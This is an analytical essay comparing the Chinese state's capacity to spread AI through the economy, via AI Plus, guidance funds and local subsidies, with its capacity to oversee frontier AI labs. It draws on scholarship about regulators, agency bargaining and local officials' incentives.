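# China's capacity to regulate frontier AI safety compared with its capacity to deploy AI

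## State capacity, frontier AI safety and the Chinese agencies involved

China is home to several of the companies that train the world's most capable artificial intelligence models, and its government both promotes and regulates them. It has a long record as a promoter. Beijing announces a goal, provinces and cities turn it into targets and subsidies, and firms and public bodies adopt the technology quickly. AI Plus, the programme for spreading AI through the economy that the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in August 2025, relies on this method. Supervising the companies that build the models is a different task, because the government has to find out what a new model can do, judge whether that is dangerous, and be able and willing to hold the model back. A state could be very good at getting AI into hospitals and factories but poor at supervising its developers, or the same administrative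 methods might work for both.

### Two kinds of state capacity

State capacity means a state's ability to get its decisions carried out. The sociologist Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two kinds of state power that people often confuse. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and put decisions into effect across the whole territory. The Chinese emperor in principle owned the entire country, but had little control over people out of his sight. Leaders of modern democracies have much less freedom to act as they please, but their states can tax people throughout the country. Mann placed the Soviet Union high on both scales, but thought it had probably given up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, and noted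 that it mobilised its society less fully than Britain did in the Second World War. A government's freedom to give any order is therefore weak evidence that officials everywhere will carry it out.

Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, focused on measuring infrastructural power and defined governance as "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. Fukuyama rejects results as a measure of a state's quality because they depend on so much besides the state. Pupils' test scores, for example, owe more to family and friends than to school spending. By the same reasoning, a few years without an AI disaster would be poor evidence of good oversight. Fukuyama also argues that capacity differs by function, level of government and region, so a single national score hides most of what an observer wants to know. In the World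 Bank's 2010 indicators, China stood at the 60th percentile for government effectiveness and the 45th for regulatory quality. The gap is suggestive, but Fukuyama is sceptical of such averages for a country whose railway ministry and central bank are such different organisations.

For AI, it is useful to distinguish a state's capacity to mobilise from its capacity to regulate. Mobilisation capacity is the ability to direct money, officials and firms towards a stated goal within a short time, as when a city puts a vehicle charger on every street in two years. Regulatory capacity is the ability to set rules, detect breaches, judge them competently and correct them consistently over time. Keeping restaurant kitchens clean requires regulatory capacity, because inspectors have to make unannounced visits year after year, know what to look for, and close politically connected restaurants as readily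 as any other. Mobilisation also tolerates more waste and has results that are easier to measure. If a fifth of the chargers break, the city still has the rest, and anyone can count them. But one unsafe kitchen can poison many people, and nobody can directly count the poisonings that inspectors prevent.

### Agencies that bargain and offices with two superiors

Many scholars of Chinese politics have worked with a model called fragmented authoritarianism since Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed it in 1988. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, judged it the most durable framework in the field. In Lieberthal's restatement of the model, published in Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992), authority below the very top is split. Every official body has a rank, and bodies of equal rank cannot command one another.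 Large matters usually fall to several bodies at once, each with what is in effect a veto, so they bargain until they reach a policy they can all accept. The top leaders can still force an outcome, but they depend on the bureaucracies to inform them and to carry out their decisions.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued draft rules on recommendation algorithms by itself in August 2021, but four agencies signed the final text. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company policy staff largely shaped China's AI rules, while Xi Jinping set a general direction and apparently took no part in the drafting. Technology firms also persuaded regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis".

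Lieberthal and colleagues based the model on interviews with economic agencies, since foreign scholars had little access to the security services or the core of the propaganda system. This is a weakness when applying the model to the CAC, which grew out of the propaganda system. The model also describes the 1980s, when China was decentralising. According to VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy*, policymaking has become markedly more centralised since 2013. The average central directive now reaches nearly three times as many prefectures as before, and local governments are twice as likely to copy directives word for word. *Provincial Power in a Centralizing China* partly disputes this, arguing that the provinces' influence over economic policy remains entrenched, in part because of the recentralisation. Both may well be right, since local officials still have to act on the directives they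 copy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024) describes local officials who respond to pressure from Beijing by documenting procedures instead of trying out solutions.

Local offices also face double subordination, meaning that each answers to two superiors. Dialogue Earth's *The logic behind China's centralisation of environmental oversight* explains that *tiao* is the vertical line running up through a ministry, and *kuai* is the horizontal line to the government of the same place. A city's environmental protection bureau traditionally reported to both the provincial bureau and the city government. According to *Local Governance in China*, a study of pollution control, the city tended to win because it supplied much of the bureau's money and the provincial bureau had no power over the city's leaders.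 One bureau employee complained that when the river runs black, the public wants the bureau chief to swim in it, though the Party secretary should be the one swimming. Beijing began moving these bureaus towards vertical control under the 2016–20 five-year plan.

The CAC's local offices work under the same arrangement. For *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (2024), Zhang, Xu and Liu spent three months in a county-level office in eastern China in 2022 and interviewed 42 current and former staff. The office above it gave occasional professional guidance, while the local Party committee controlled staffing, budgets, promotions and punishments. Seven formal employees had to monitor more than 60 social media platforms in a district of over half a million people, and they managed by hiring a private monitoring company and borrowing staff from elsewhere. The case shows how few routine staff a local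 office can have, even when the regulator looks powerful in Beijing. It isn't direct evidence about oversight of the labs, because county offices don't handle frontier models.

### The agencies with a hand in AI

The CAC is the lead regulator of AI services offered to the public. It drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and it runs the registry in which providers declare their algorithms. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes it as one institution with two nameplates, both a state regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission, which sits under the Party's Central Committee and outside the State Council's system. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) says this position gives the CAC more political weight than an ordinary ministry. In July 2021 the CAC opened a review of the ride-hailing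 company DiDi two days after DiDi's New York share offering. A year later it fined the company US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

Most of the other agencies have narrower responsibilities for AI, and several have a stake in its growth. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and sets technical standards for it. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, coordinates investment, data centres and the deployment of AI across the economy. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and shapes innovation strategy, and one of its vice ministers has represented China at international AI safety meetings.

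The Ministry of Public Security investigates cybercrime and enforces network security rules on companies, while the Ministry of State Security deals with intelligence and threats to the state. The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, though the NDRC can step in when a case involves strategic technology. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards that turn the CAC's general rules into tests a company can run. It also helped produce the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework's second version, from September 2025, covers cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as well as loss of human control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a mid-2026 briefing on planned US-China talks on AI safety, found no single Chinese body that both specialised in evaluating frontier models and held authority across all these fields.

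### The labs and the meaning of "safety"

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains models at or near the highest level of general capability. In China the main ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei also train large models. Most of these companies are private. DeepSeek, for example, came out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, according to a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The state can still influence private firms. A fund overseen by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) takes "golden shares" in major digital companies, which are small stakes that carry special rights over how the company is run.

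Frontier AI safety means preventing severe harm from the most capable models. The main worries are misuse, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and loss of human control over a model that acts on its own. Content security is the separate task of keeping a public service from producing material that the authorities forbid, especially about politics. A chatbot that refuses every question about Tiananmen could still help an attacker write malware. The lack of a political filter also doesn't make a model a frontier risk, and a small model without one might be harmless in that respect.

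Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". *Rengong zhineng anquan*, usually translated as "AI safety", can refer to a model that escapes human control, a stolen database or a prohibited opinion about Taiwan. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warns foreign readers not to assume that Chinese officials mean the same thing by the phrase as Western researchers do. Its main example is a 2025 standard that requires developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Developers must also test their models on at least 2,000 questions and update the questions every month.

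According to the Carnegie Endowment, the meaning of "AI safety" in China is widening. Before late 2022 the phrase referred largely to content control, but senior academics and experts close to the government have since begun to speak of catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Chinese experts and framework documents now name frontier risks, while the standard for public chatbots puts political content first. Anyone counting Chinese "AI safety" measures therefore has to check which risk each one addresses.

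### Four tests for an overseer

To act on a safety risk, an overseer needs information, expertise, authority and motive.

A regulator needs information about a model in time to act on it, and from a source other than the lab. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the lab publishes for anyone to run and alter, the information has to arrive before publication, since nobody can recall the copies. Chinese officials know the problem of self-reported data from economic statistics. *Local Governance in China* cites a WikiLeaks disclosure that higher levels of government judge local growth by electricity use, rail cargo and bank lending rather than by the GDP figures that local governments report. An AI regulator would meet these requirements if it could examine unreleased models itself, or if it received reports of incidents and large training runs that it had some way to check.

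The overseer must also be able to interpret the information. Fukuyama treats the professional training of officials as a critical measure of capacity, and frontier AI safety demands a lot of expertise because judging whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a bioweapon takes biologists as well as engineers. The overseer doesn't have to employ all these experts. It meets the requirement if it, or an institute working for it, can run its own tests and defend its interpretation of the results against the lab's. Checking that a company has filled in its self-assessment would not be enough.

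A regulator has authority if it can delay a release, order changes or withdraw a service, and the lab and the rest of the government comply. Where agencies of equal rank bargain, a legal power may be of little use if a ministry that favours the lab can block it. The most convincing evidence of authority would be a regulator holding back a commercially important model because of a dangerous capability.

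Motive is the hardest to observe. Promotions, budgets and punishments are better evidence of it than leaders' speeches about risk. The state meets the test for motive if officials can expect to be penalized for ignoring a warning about a model but not for slowing a launch with good reason, even when the delay reduces growth or embarrasses a national champion.

A failure on any one of the four can let a dangerous model through. Mobilisation needs less. A province can go a long way towards getting AI into its factories with only authority and motive, because adoption is easy to count and the firms supply the expertise.

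### AI policy since 2017

According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders loosen their control of AI companies when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, after a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated heavy investment, with little regulation. Confidence and a strong economy then led to a crackdown from 2020 to late 2022, in which regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba US$2.8 billion and wrote the first algorithm rules, with the CAC in the lead. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence just as economic growth fell to 3.1 per cent. In April 2023 the CAC still proposed requiring generative AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, but after scholars and companies objected,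 it issued a softer version in July, with the NDRC as second signatory. The success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 restored the leadership's confidence while the economy stayed weak, so for the first time confidence favoured tighter control while the economy favoured looser control. Three completed periods are limited evidence for a general pattern, and the crackdown concerned content, data and market power rather than dangerous capabilities. A new round of tightening might therefore not address frontier safety.

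## How the state speeds up AI deployment

The AI Plus initiative shows how Beijing turns a general aim of spreading AI into tasks for officials across the country. About seven months after DeepSeek released R1, the State Council sent *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) to every provincial government and central ministry. It names six fields in which they should spread AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The document sets only a general goal for 2035, that China will have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

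Smart terminals are devices with AI built in, such as connected cars, phones, computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks for its user. The document doesn't define the 70 per cent rate, which could refer to people, households, companies or devices on sale. Phone and computer makers are adding AI functions to their new models anyway, so if the rate refers to devices, ordinary replacement of old ones would take China much of the way to the target, even if no factory changed how it works.

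### From a target to local money

The rest of the document calls for government funding and procurement, "patient capital" that can wait years for a return, national pilot bases where companies try out applications before wider use, and rules that tolerate failed trials. The NDRC coordinates the programme, and each region should adapt it to local conditions and produce "tangible results". One paragraph on risk calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but gives no numbers or dates.

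Ministries then write plans for their own sectors, usually with numerical targets. The manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls for 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" that other manufacturers can copy and three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing. For the energy sector, the National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration promised research platforms and training bases in *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025). The government's annual work report in March 2026 called for an expansion of AI Plus and large-scale commercial use in key sectors, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

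Provinces issue most of China's AI policy documents but seem to do little to change the direction of policy. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) used a trained text classifier to compare pairs of related Chinese AI policy documents from 1980 to 2024. Most of the pairs came from the provinces. Directional changes, in which one document moves policy away from another, were more frequent among central documents, especially under Xi Jinping. This fits VoxChina's finding that local governments increasingly copy central directives word for word. However, the classifier compares only wording, and two provinces with nearly identical plans may spend very different amounts on them.

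Companies get practical support from city and district governments. American Affairs lists data centres, compute vouchers, industry funds, procurement mandates and start-up incubators among the state's tools. A compute voucher is a subsidy for renting processing time, one of the largest costs of training or running a model. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, adds office space, faster logistics and meetings with city and provincial leaders. Companies often described the meetings as the most valuable help. In return, local governments increasingly want shares in the start-ups. Firms that plan to sell abroad often resist, since foreign customers and regulators may distrust a company with a state shareholder.

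The sequence moved quickly for humanoid robots. In November 2023, MIIT published guidelines that called them a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon issued action plans and set up funds. Within two years there were more than 150 manufacturers, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese start-ups working on AI for robots and other machines closed 610 funding rounds worth about 50 billion yuan (US$7 billion). Output is modest by comparison. Unitree, the best-known maker, publicly said it built just over 5,000 humanoids in 2025, according to testimony to a US House committee by Brookings Institution researcher Chan (2026).

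### What the Five-Year Plan adds

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, continues AI Plus through 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that it is the first such plan since the current kind of AI became popular and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, reports that a new planning law requires ministries and local governments to make working arrangements that follow the plan, and gives the plan's major projects priority for central funds.

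In the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the numerical target most closely related to AI is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which should rise from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. EUCLERA's English translation labels this target "anticipatory", a term Chinese planners use for results they expect mainly from markets. Targets for carbon emissions, air quality and grain capacity are "binding", meaning that governments are directly responsible for meeting them. The plan therefore requires officials to work on AI but doesn't hold them to a numerical target for it.

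The plan is more specific about computing, calling for a national system to monitor computing power and direct it to where users need it, feasibility studies for very large clusters of AI chips, and lower computing costs for small firms. Governments may buy or lease computing services themselves. The plan's listed uses for AI range from balancing the electricity grid to assisting diagnosis in local clinics, and include "AI experience centers" for consumers. A separate chapter promises stronger algorithm registration and security assessment, and a system for managing AI risks over a product's whole life, but the plan's table of main indicators has none for these measures.

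### What the money and data have bought

Much of the state's funding for AI companies comes through government guidance funds, which use public capital to draw private capital into favoured industries. According to Wang, these funds had 7.7 trillion yuan (US$1.1 trillion) in committed capital by the end of 2024, which may exceed the amount paid in. Nearly a quarter of their capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. In January 2025 MIIT and the Ministry of Finance added a 60 billion yuan fund for AI, and within a year the NDRC and the Ministry of Finance launched a 100 billion yuan venture fund for AI and other priority technologies.

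The managers of national funds usually invest in regional funds rather than picking companies themselves. The regional funds invest in smaller funds, usually run by private investors, and each layer adds its own conditions. For example, a city may require a company to put some of the money back into the local economy. Wang found that investment horizons of 15 to 20 years at the top shrink to three to five years by the time the money reaches companies, partly because local officials change posts that often. This makes the system poor at funding research that takes a decade, but better at getting existing products into local use.

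*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares government and private venture funds to assess whether the government funds choose well. The government funds were spread more widely across the country, and the firms they backed looked weaker beforehand but then grew faster than those with private backing. Private funds tended to follow government ones, especially when a firm without a strong record had backing from its local government. Among AI firms with both kinds of investor, 71 per cent received government money first, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI).

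Private investors might follow the state because local officials know things about local firms that distant investors don't, and state investment passes that information on. They might also follow because a firm with official backing can expect contracts and help if it gets into trouble, whatever the quality of its technology. Faster growth is consistent with both explanations. SCCEI considers it still unclear whether the gain in innovation justifies the size of the investment. Local governments are unlikely to wait for an answer before investing more. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) found that government venture investment had grown rapidly since 2014, at rates that gradually overtook those of private funds.

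The state can also help a company by giving it data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies facial recognition firms that won contracts from public security agencies. A firm that serves the police may get access to large amounts of surveillance video, train its algorithm on the video, and use what it learns in products for shops or offices. The paper uses each agency's capacity to collect video to estimate how much data came with its contracts. It then compares the commercial software that firms produced before and after a contract, and does so for both data-rich and data-scarce contracts, with a third comparison to remove other influences.

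Beraja and colleagues report that firms with data-rich government contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than firms with data-poor ones. Since both groups had won government contracts, money or prestige alone can't easily explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence that the Chinese state has caused commercial AI development. How far the finding extends to today's large language models is less certain, because they learn mainly from text that no police force controls. Medicine may be closer to the original case. One health company told Graylin and colleagues that it had free access to data on about 300 million patients a year.

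In *Full Stack*, a study from the US think tank RAND, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) reviewed Chinese policy at each level of AI technology, from chips and computing through models to applications. They concluded that private companies' innovation had driven most of the industry's growth, while state support for research, talent, computing and applications had made the industry more competitive. They expected the policy to speed up China's progress, but not to remove the chip shortage caused by US export controls. The study is an expert assessment with no comparison group, so it can't measure how much slower the industry would have grown without state support.

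In a separate summary of *China's AI industrial policy* (2025), Chan wrote that Chinese policymakers want productivity gains across the economy, particularly in robotics and industrial automation. They are not focused on a race to artificial general intelligence, Chan wrote, although DeepSeek and some other companies are. If that is right, the officials who promote AI have focused mostly on its uses and given relatively little attention to the most capable models as a distinct problem.

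### Ding's argument and the evidence since

All this activity could still leave most of the economy unchanged. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that observers overrate China because they focus on what it invents and neglect how widely it uses inventions. In Ding's account, a general-purpose technology such as electricity makes a country richer only when thousands of ordinary firms adopt it, which can take decades. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists but spread new technology poorly. In the late nineteenth century, the United States trailed Europe in science but adopted new methods quickly.

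Ding sorted the indicators of an international innovation index into measures of invention and measures of diffusion, and found that China ranked around thirty places lower on diffusion than on invention. Chinese businesses had been slow to take up cloud computing and industrial software, for example. High-speed rail and mobile payments gave foreigners a misleading impression of how well technology spreads in China, because a national rail operator or a giant consumer platform can roll out a technology without persuading many small manufacturers to adopt it. This directly challenges the idea that China's mobilisation capacity is high, and suggests that the state is good at flagship projects but less good at the slow work of spreading skills and equipment among ordinary firms.

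AI has since spread very fast among the public. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, about half the population and 98 million more than six months earlier, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). The most common use was asking questions. The user count comes from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that has traditionally relied on telephone surveys to count internet users. It is probably good enough to show the broad scale, but it is weak evidence of how much each person uses AI or whether the use makes anyone more productive.

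Figures from city governments need more caution. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) claims that the capital's leading models have 1.439 billion registered users, receive 746 million calls a day and serve more than 30,000 institutions. The first number is larger than China's population, presumably because it adds up accounts across many services and so counts a person with five accounts five times. None of the figures come from a survey, and the article's headline is about the city's national ranking.

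Good evidence about firms is scarcer. Use of models on China's public clouds reached 536.7 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) in the first half of 2025, nearly five times the total for all of 2024, according to Wang. The figure measures real activity, but a popular consumer app can produce as many tokens as many factories. Companies' own statements are less reliable, because a firm that hopes for a subsidy has a reason to describe an ordinary software upgrade as AI. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) used signs of AI adoption to predict which Chinese firms would get into financial trouble, and cautioned that such signs probably reflect firms' strategic responses to policy as well as genuine use.

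Government use is even harder to measure. One of the few counts comes from Hong Kong, which has its own administration. Graylin and colleagues report that more than 800 officers there were using a locally built document assistant in November 2024, and that the trial had grown to more than 70 departments by April 2025. On the mainland, the Five-Year Plan calls for using large language models in government work "in a safe, prudent, and orderly manner" but sets no target for how many offices should use them.

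Revenue gives Ding's argument some support. Graylin and colleagues found that text models and general assistants earned little inside China, and that the labs' growth increasingly came from customers abroad. Ordinary Chinese companies would probably pay more for these tools if they depended on them, though a long price war and free open-weight models also keep revenue down. The use of robots is evidence against his argument. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on countries' control over AI, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for China's large share of the world's industrial robot installations. A robot on an assembly line is much closer to the diffusion Ding had in mind than a chatbot on a phone. His argument now looks weak for consumer services and manufacturing equipment, but it may still hold for business software.

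### Idle data centres and duplicated projects

Wang describes waste in data centre construction. Between 2023 and 2024, developers proposed more than 500 projects. A national plan was supposed to steer data centres to western provinces, where power is cheap, but many of the proposals were for elsewhere. Many of the finished centres have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Chan also mentions poorly built data centres as a problem for the national computing network. Labs complain that they can't get enough computing power, which is possible even while data centres stand idle because older or badly connected chips are of little use for training a large model. In their RAND study, Chan and colleagues also criticise the way the state allocates chips among companies.

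Duplication was as bad among the models. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40 per cent of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called this a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power. Investors told Wang that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in two years. That figure probably uses a broad definition of an AI company, since by the official count only 10,740 firms now work on large models, agents, robotics and related fields.

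The NDRC has told local governments to avoid duplicate investment and has tightened data centre approvals, and the Five-Year Plan warns against "low-efficiency or ineffective investment". Wang found that the wider campaign against excessive competition had so far produced no meaningful results. The central government is asking local governments to hold back on the same technology it has told them to promote, and a mayor who builds too little also takes a risk.

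Wang nonetheless argues that the waste is part of how the policy works. When too many companies have too much capacity, they cut their prices, and the technology spreads. China had about 500 electric vehicle ventures between 2015 and 2019. Roughly 400 later closed, and the survivors' cars were cheap enough to compete anywhere. BYD overtook Tesla in sales of battery-electric cars in 2025. In AI, the price war cut the cost of using Chinese models by more than 90 per cent. The comparison leaves out industries where the state spent heavily without producing a company like BYD. Better algorithms also made models cheaper in countries with no such policy, so overcapacity can't explain the whole fall in price.

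### How much credit belongs to private competition

Most of the leading companies are private, and several succeeded without the state choosing them as champions. In this view, the state mainly supplied engineers, electricity and a protected home market, and competition between companies explains the rest of their success. Jernite and colleagues counted the organisations that, since the start of 2025, had published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Fifteen were Chinese, four were American and eight came from elsewhere. The count excludes US companies that keep their largest models closed, but it shows how many Chinese developers compete at this scale.

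Planning and competition are hard to separate as explanations for the speed of China's AI deployment, because the state paid for much of the competition. State capital made up 82 per cent of the new money that investors put into Chinese venture funds in 2024, according to Wang. Local governments also compete, and each wants its own robot maker or model company. Jernite and colleagues argue that Chinese policymakers assume there will be many viable competitors and try to keep any one of them from controlling a sector. Planners who back dozens of firms don't need to know which will win, because market competition determines that. The number of competing models has already begun to fall. Graylin and colleagues saw far fewer at the Shanghai conference than the 100 or more displayed a year earlier.

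The state has a high capacity to mobilise for AI. It can get money, buildings and companies into a field within two or three years, but it has much less control over whether they are the right ones.

### What this machinery needs

The method depends on results that officials can count, such as benchmark enterprises and registered users. The count doesn't have to be very accurate, because a city that exaggerates its AI use by a third has still probably increased it. The method also works because so many people gain from taking part, which means Beijing needs to give few direct orders. A start-up gets cheap computing, an investor gets a signal about where public money is going, a chip maker gets orders, and a local leader gets a project to show.

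Finally, the State Council asks for "fault tolerance" in trials of AI applications, and the national programme can survive the failure of most of its firms, but the people who run those firms have less protection. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a clause requiring the company to buy back the investor's shares if it misses a target, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Wang reports that funds have begun to enforce these clauses aggressively and to put founders who can't pay on a national blacklist of debtors.

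Holding back a dangerous model offers few of these advantages, since the lab loses sales and the city has one less success to report. Research on China also covers how errors get corrected much less than it covers deployment. *Who Can Change Course?* looked for cases in which someone challenged an AI system, received a reasoned response and saw the problem fixed. The studies of China it reviewed documented mandates and deployment priorities more fully than such cases.

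## What local officials gain and risk

The Party secretary and the mayor of a Chinese city have a large say in which companies get land, money and computing power. The city's regulators often depend on them for budgets and promotions. A regulator who wants to slow down an AI company therefore needs support from people who may have recruited that company. Whether they give it will depend partly on how much the company's success would help their careers and what they would lose if there were an accident.

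### Scorecards and veto targets

The Party assesses its local leaders every year. *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (Edin 2003) describes how this worked in the late 1990s in townships, the lowest level of government. Township leaders signed contracts with the county above them. The head of one Shandong township promised industrial output of 700 million yuan for 1997 and profits of 54 million. Economic targets like these were usually "hard", and meeting them brought bonuses and political credit. "Soft" targets mattered less. Veto targets mattered most, because missing one could cancel an official's other achievements for the year. Family planning and social order were veto targets everywhere Edin did fieldwork. In one Zhejiang county, a demonstration of more than 50 people was enough to trigger the veto.

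Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, reproduce a more recent scorecard, which Laiwu district in Shandong used in 2017 for the leaders of its townships. It has 38 items and a total of 1,000 points. These are some of the entries:

| Item | Effect on the assessment |
|---|---|
| Building projects | 100 points |
| Attracting businesses and investment | 100 points |
| Fiscal revenue | 80 points |
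| Safety of food and farm produce | 50 points |
| Energy saving and environmental protection | 40 points |
| Technological innovation | 10 points |
| Workplace, school and fire safety | Deductions of up to 10 points each |
| Workplace safety, major food safety incidents, deaths in large fires, pollution totals | Veto |

Chinese officials already answer for some kinds of safety, and a veto outweighs any number of points for growth. Beijing has long used accident and pollution targets this way. But a high score doesn't lead directly to promotion. The points inform only one of five parts of a leader's appraisal, which also covers virtue, ability, diligence and integrity. Colleagues and subordinates vote on all five, and the Party committee one level up decides the final rating. Su and Tao found no firm rule that a good rating earns promotion. Officials in the Party's central personnel department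 admitted they basically ignored the ratings when choosing provincial leaders.

A bad rating has clearer consequences. If more than a third of the voters judge a leader incompetent, the leader may lose the post. Su and Tao conclude that the system is mainly a way to punish poor performers, though it doesn't punish many. Gansu province assessed 2,038 leading officials in 2021 and found only 1 per cent unqualified.

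Local leaders also leave their posts quickly. The recommended term is five years, but Eaton and Kostka (2014), in *Authoritarian Environmentalism Undermined?*, found that 898 city Party secretaries appointed between 1993 and 2011 stayed an average of 3.8 years. The average fell from 4.2 years in the 1990s to 3.3 between 2002 and 2011. Rotation helps Beijing because a leader from elsewhere is less likely to side with local interests, and each successor can report what the last one did wrong.

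Local leaders prefer projects they can finish and show to their superiors, as Eaton and Kostka found in environmental policy after 89 interviews in three provinces. The same problem probably applies to AI. A mayor can open an industrial park for AI start-ups within three years, while several years of careful supervision produce nothing visible to show superiors. The harm from poor supervision may appear only after the mayor has left.

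### The dispute over growth and promotion

For years the best-known explanation for local leaders' enthusiasm for growth was the promotion tournament, the theory that leaders compete to produce growth because the Party promotes those whose economies grow fastest. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, studied the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995. They found that leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's term mattered more than growth in a single year.

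Later studies have mostly failed to confirm this. Pang, Keng and Zhang (2023), in *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?*, list ten tests of the theory, including the original. Three found that growth or revenue improved a leader's chances of promotion, and five found no significant effect. The other two found an effect for county leaders but not for city or provincial leaders.

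In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, Wiebe (2021) re-examined the main papers that had reported a promotion tournament among city leaders, and concluded that their results came from data errors or disappeared after reasonable changes to the statistical model. Pang and colleagues point out that these weren't strict replications, because Wiebe didn't have the original data. Su and Tao similarly found that economic growth didn't improve provincial leaders' chances of promotion between 1978 and 2020, but having worked with a central leader did.

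Connections may also strengthen the effect of growth on promotion. In *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found that growth was correlated with promotion between 1993 and 2009, and more strongly for provincial leaders who had once worked alongside top politicians. Pang and colleagues count this paper among the null results, which seems a little harsh.

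Superiors may also reward results that never happened. *The Limits of Meritocracy* examines how well mayors enforced the one-child policy. Mayors' self-reported results predicted promotion, but a measure they couldn't manipulate did not. The paper's explanation is that the government wants to promote capable people but underestimates how much mayors misreport. If so, a mayor could get credit for AI safety by falsely reporting that every local company had passed its checks.

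Pang and colleagues also tested whether competition for promotion makes leaders work harder. If it does, those in a close contest should make more effort than those with little chance of promotion or little competition. The researchers measured effort by city governments' spending and borrowing from 2000 to 2015, and found no significant difference.

The tournament is therefore a weak explanation of what city and provincial leaders do. The evidence is better for counties, although both studies that found an effect there use data from 1999 to 2007. The county evidence matters for AI because many of the subsidies come from urban districts, which are roughly the counterpart of counties. Local leaders also have reasons other than promotion to want growth. A 1994 tax reform moved revenue from local governments to Beijing, and Wiebe suggests that leaders may have pursued growth to replace the lost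 money. A successful AI company also pays taxes and hires people.

### Selective implementation

No local government can carry out every order with equal energy. In *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, O'Brien and Li (1999) found that rural officials pressed villagers to pay taxes, practise birth control and cremate their dead, but ignored orders that forbade excessive fees and the use of force against villagers. They trace this to the way the Party manages its officials. A superior can easily count births and tax receipts but has much more trouble finding out how officials treated people while collecting the money. Some villagers fought back by demanding that officials obey the centre's own rules.

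Edin puts more responsibility on Beijing, arguing that the centre had enough control over local leaders to enforce limits on farmers' burdens, but cared more about other goals and had conflicting policies. AI safety needs better indicators if measurement is the problem, but if Edin is right, a new indicator will do little as long as officials believe that Beijing cares more about growth. The veto on social order supports Edin, since Beijing made officials take a complicated matter seriously by giving it a crude measure and a severe penalty.

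AI safety is much harder to measure than AI growth, and few local offices could judge whether a lab would delay a dangerous model. AI safety doesn't appear in any of the scorecards that Su and Tao reproduce. But the newest are from 2017 and 2018, before the issue reached local government, so they are weak evidence of current practice. Many places don't publish their scoring, so some may have added AI safety since.

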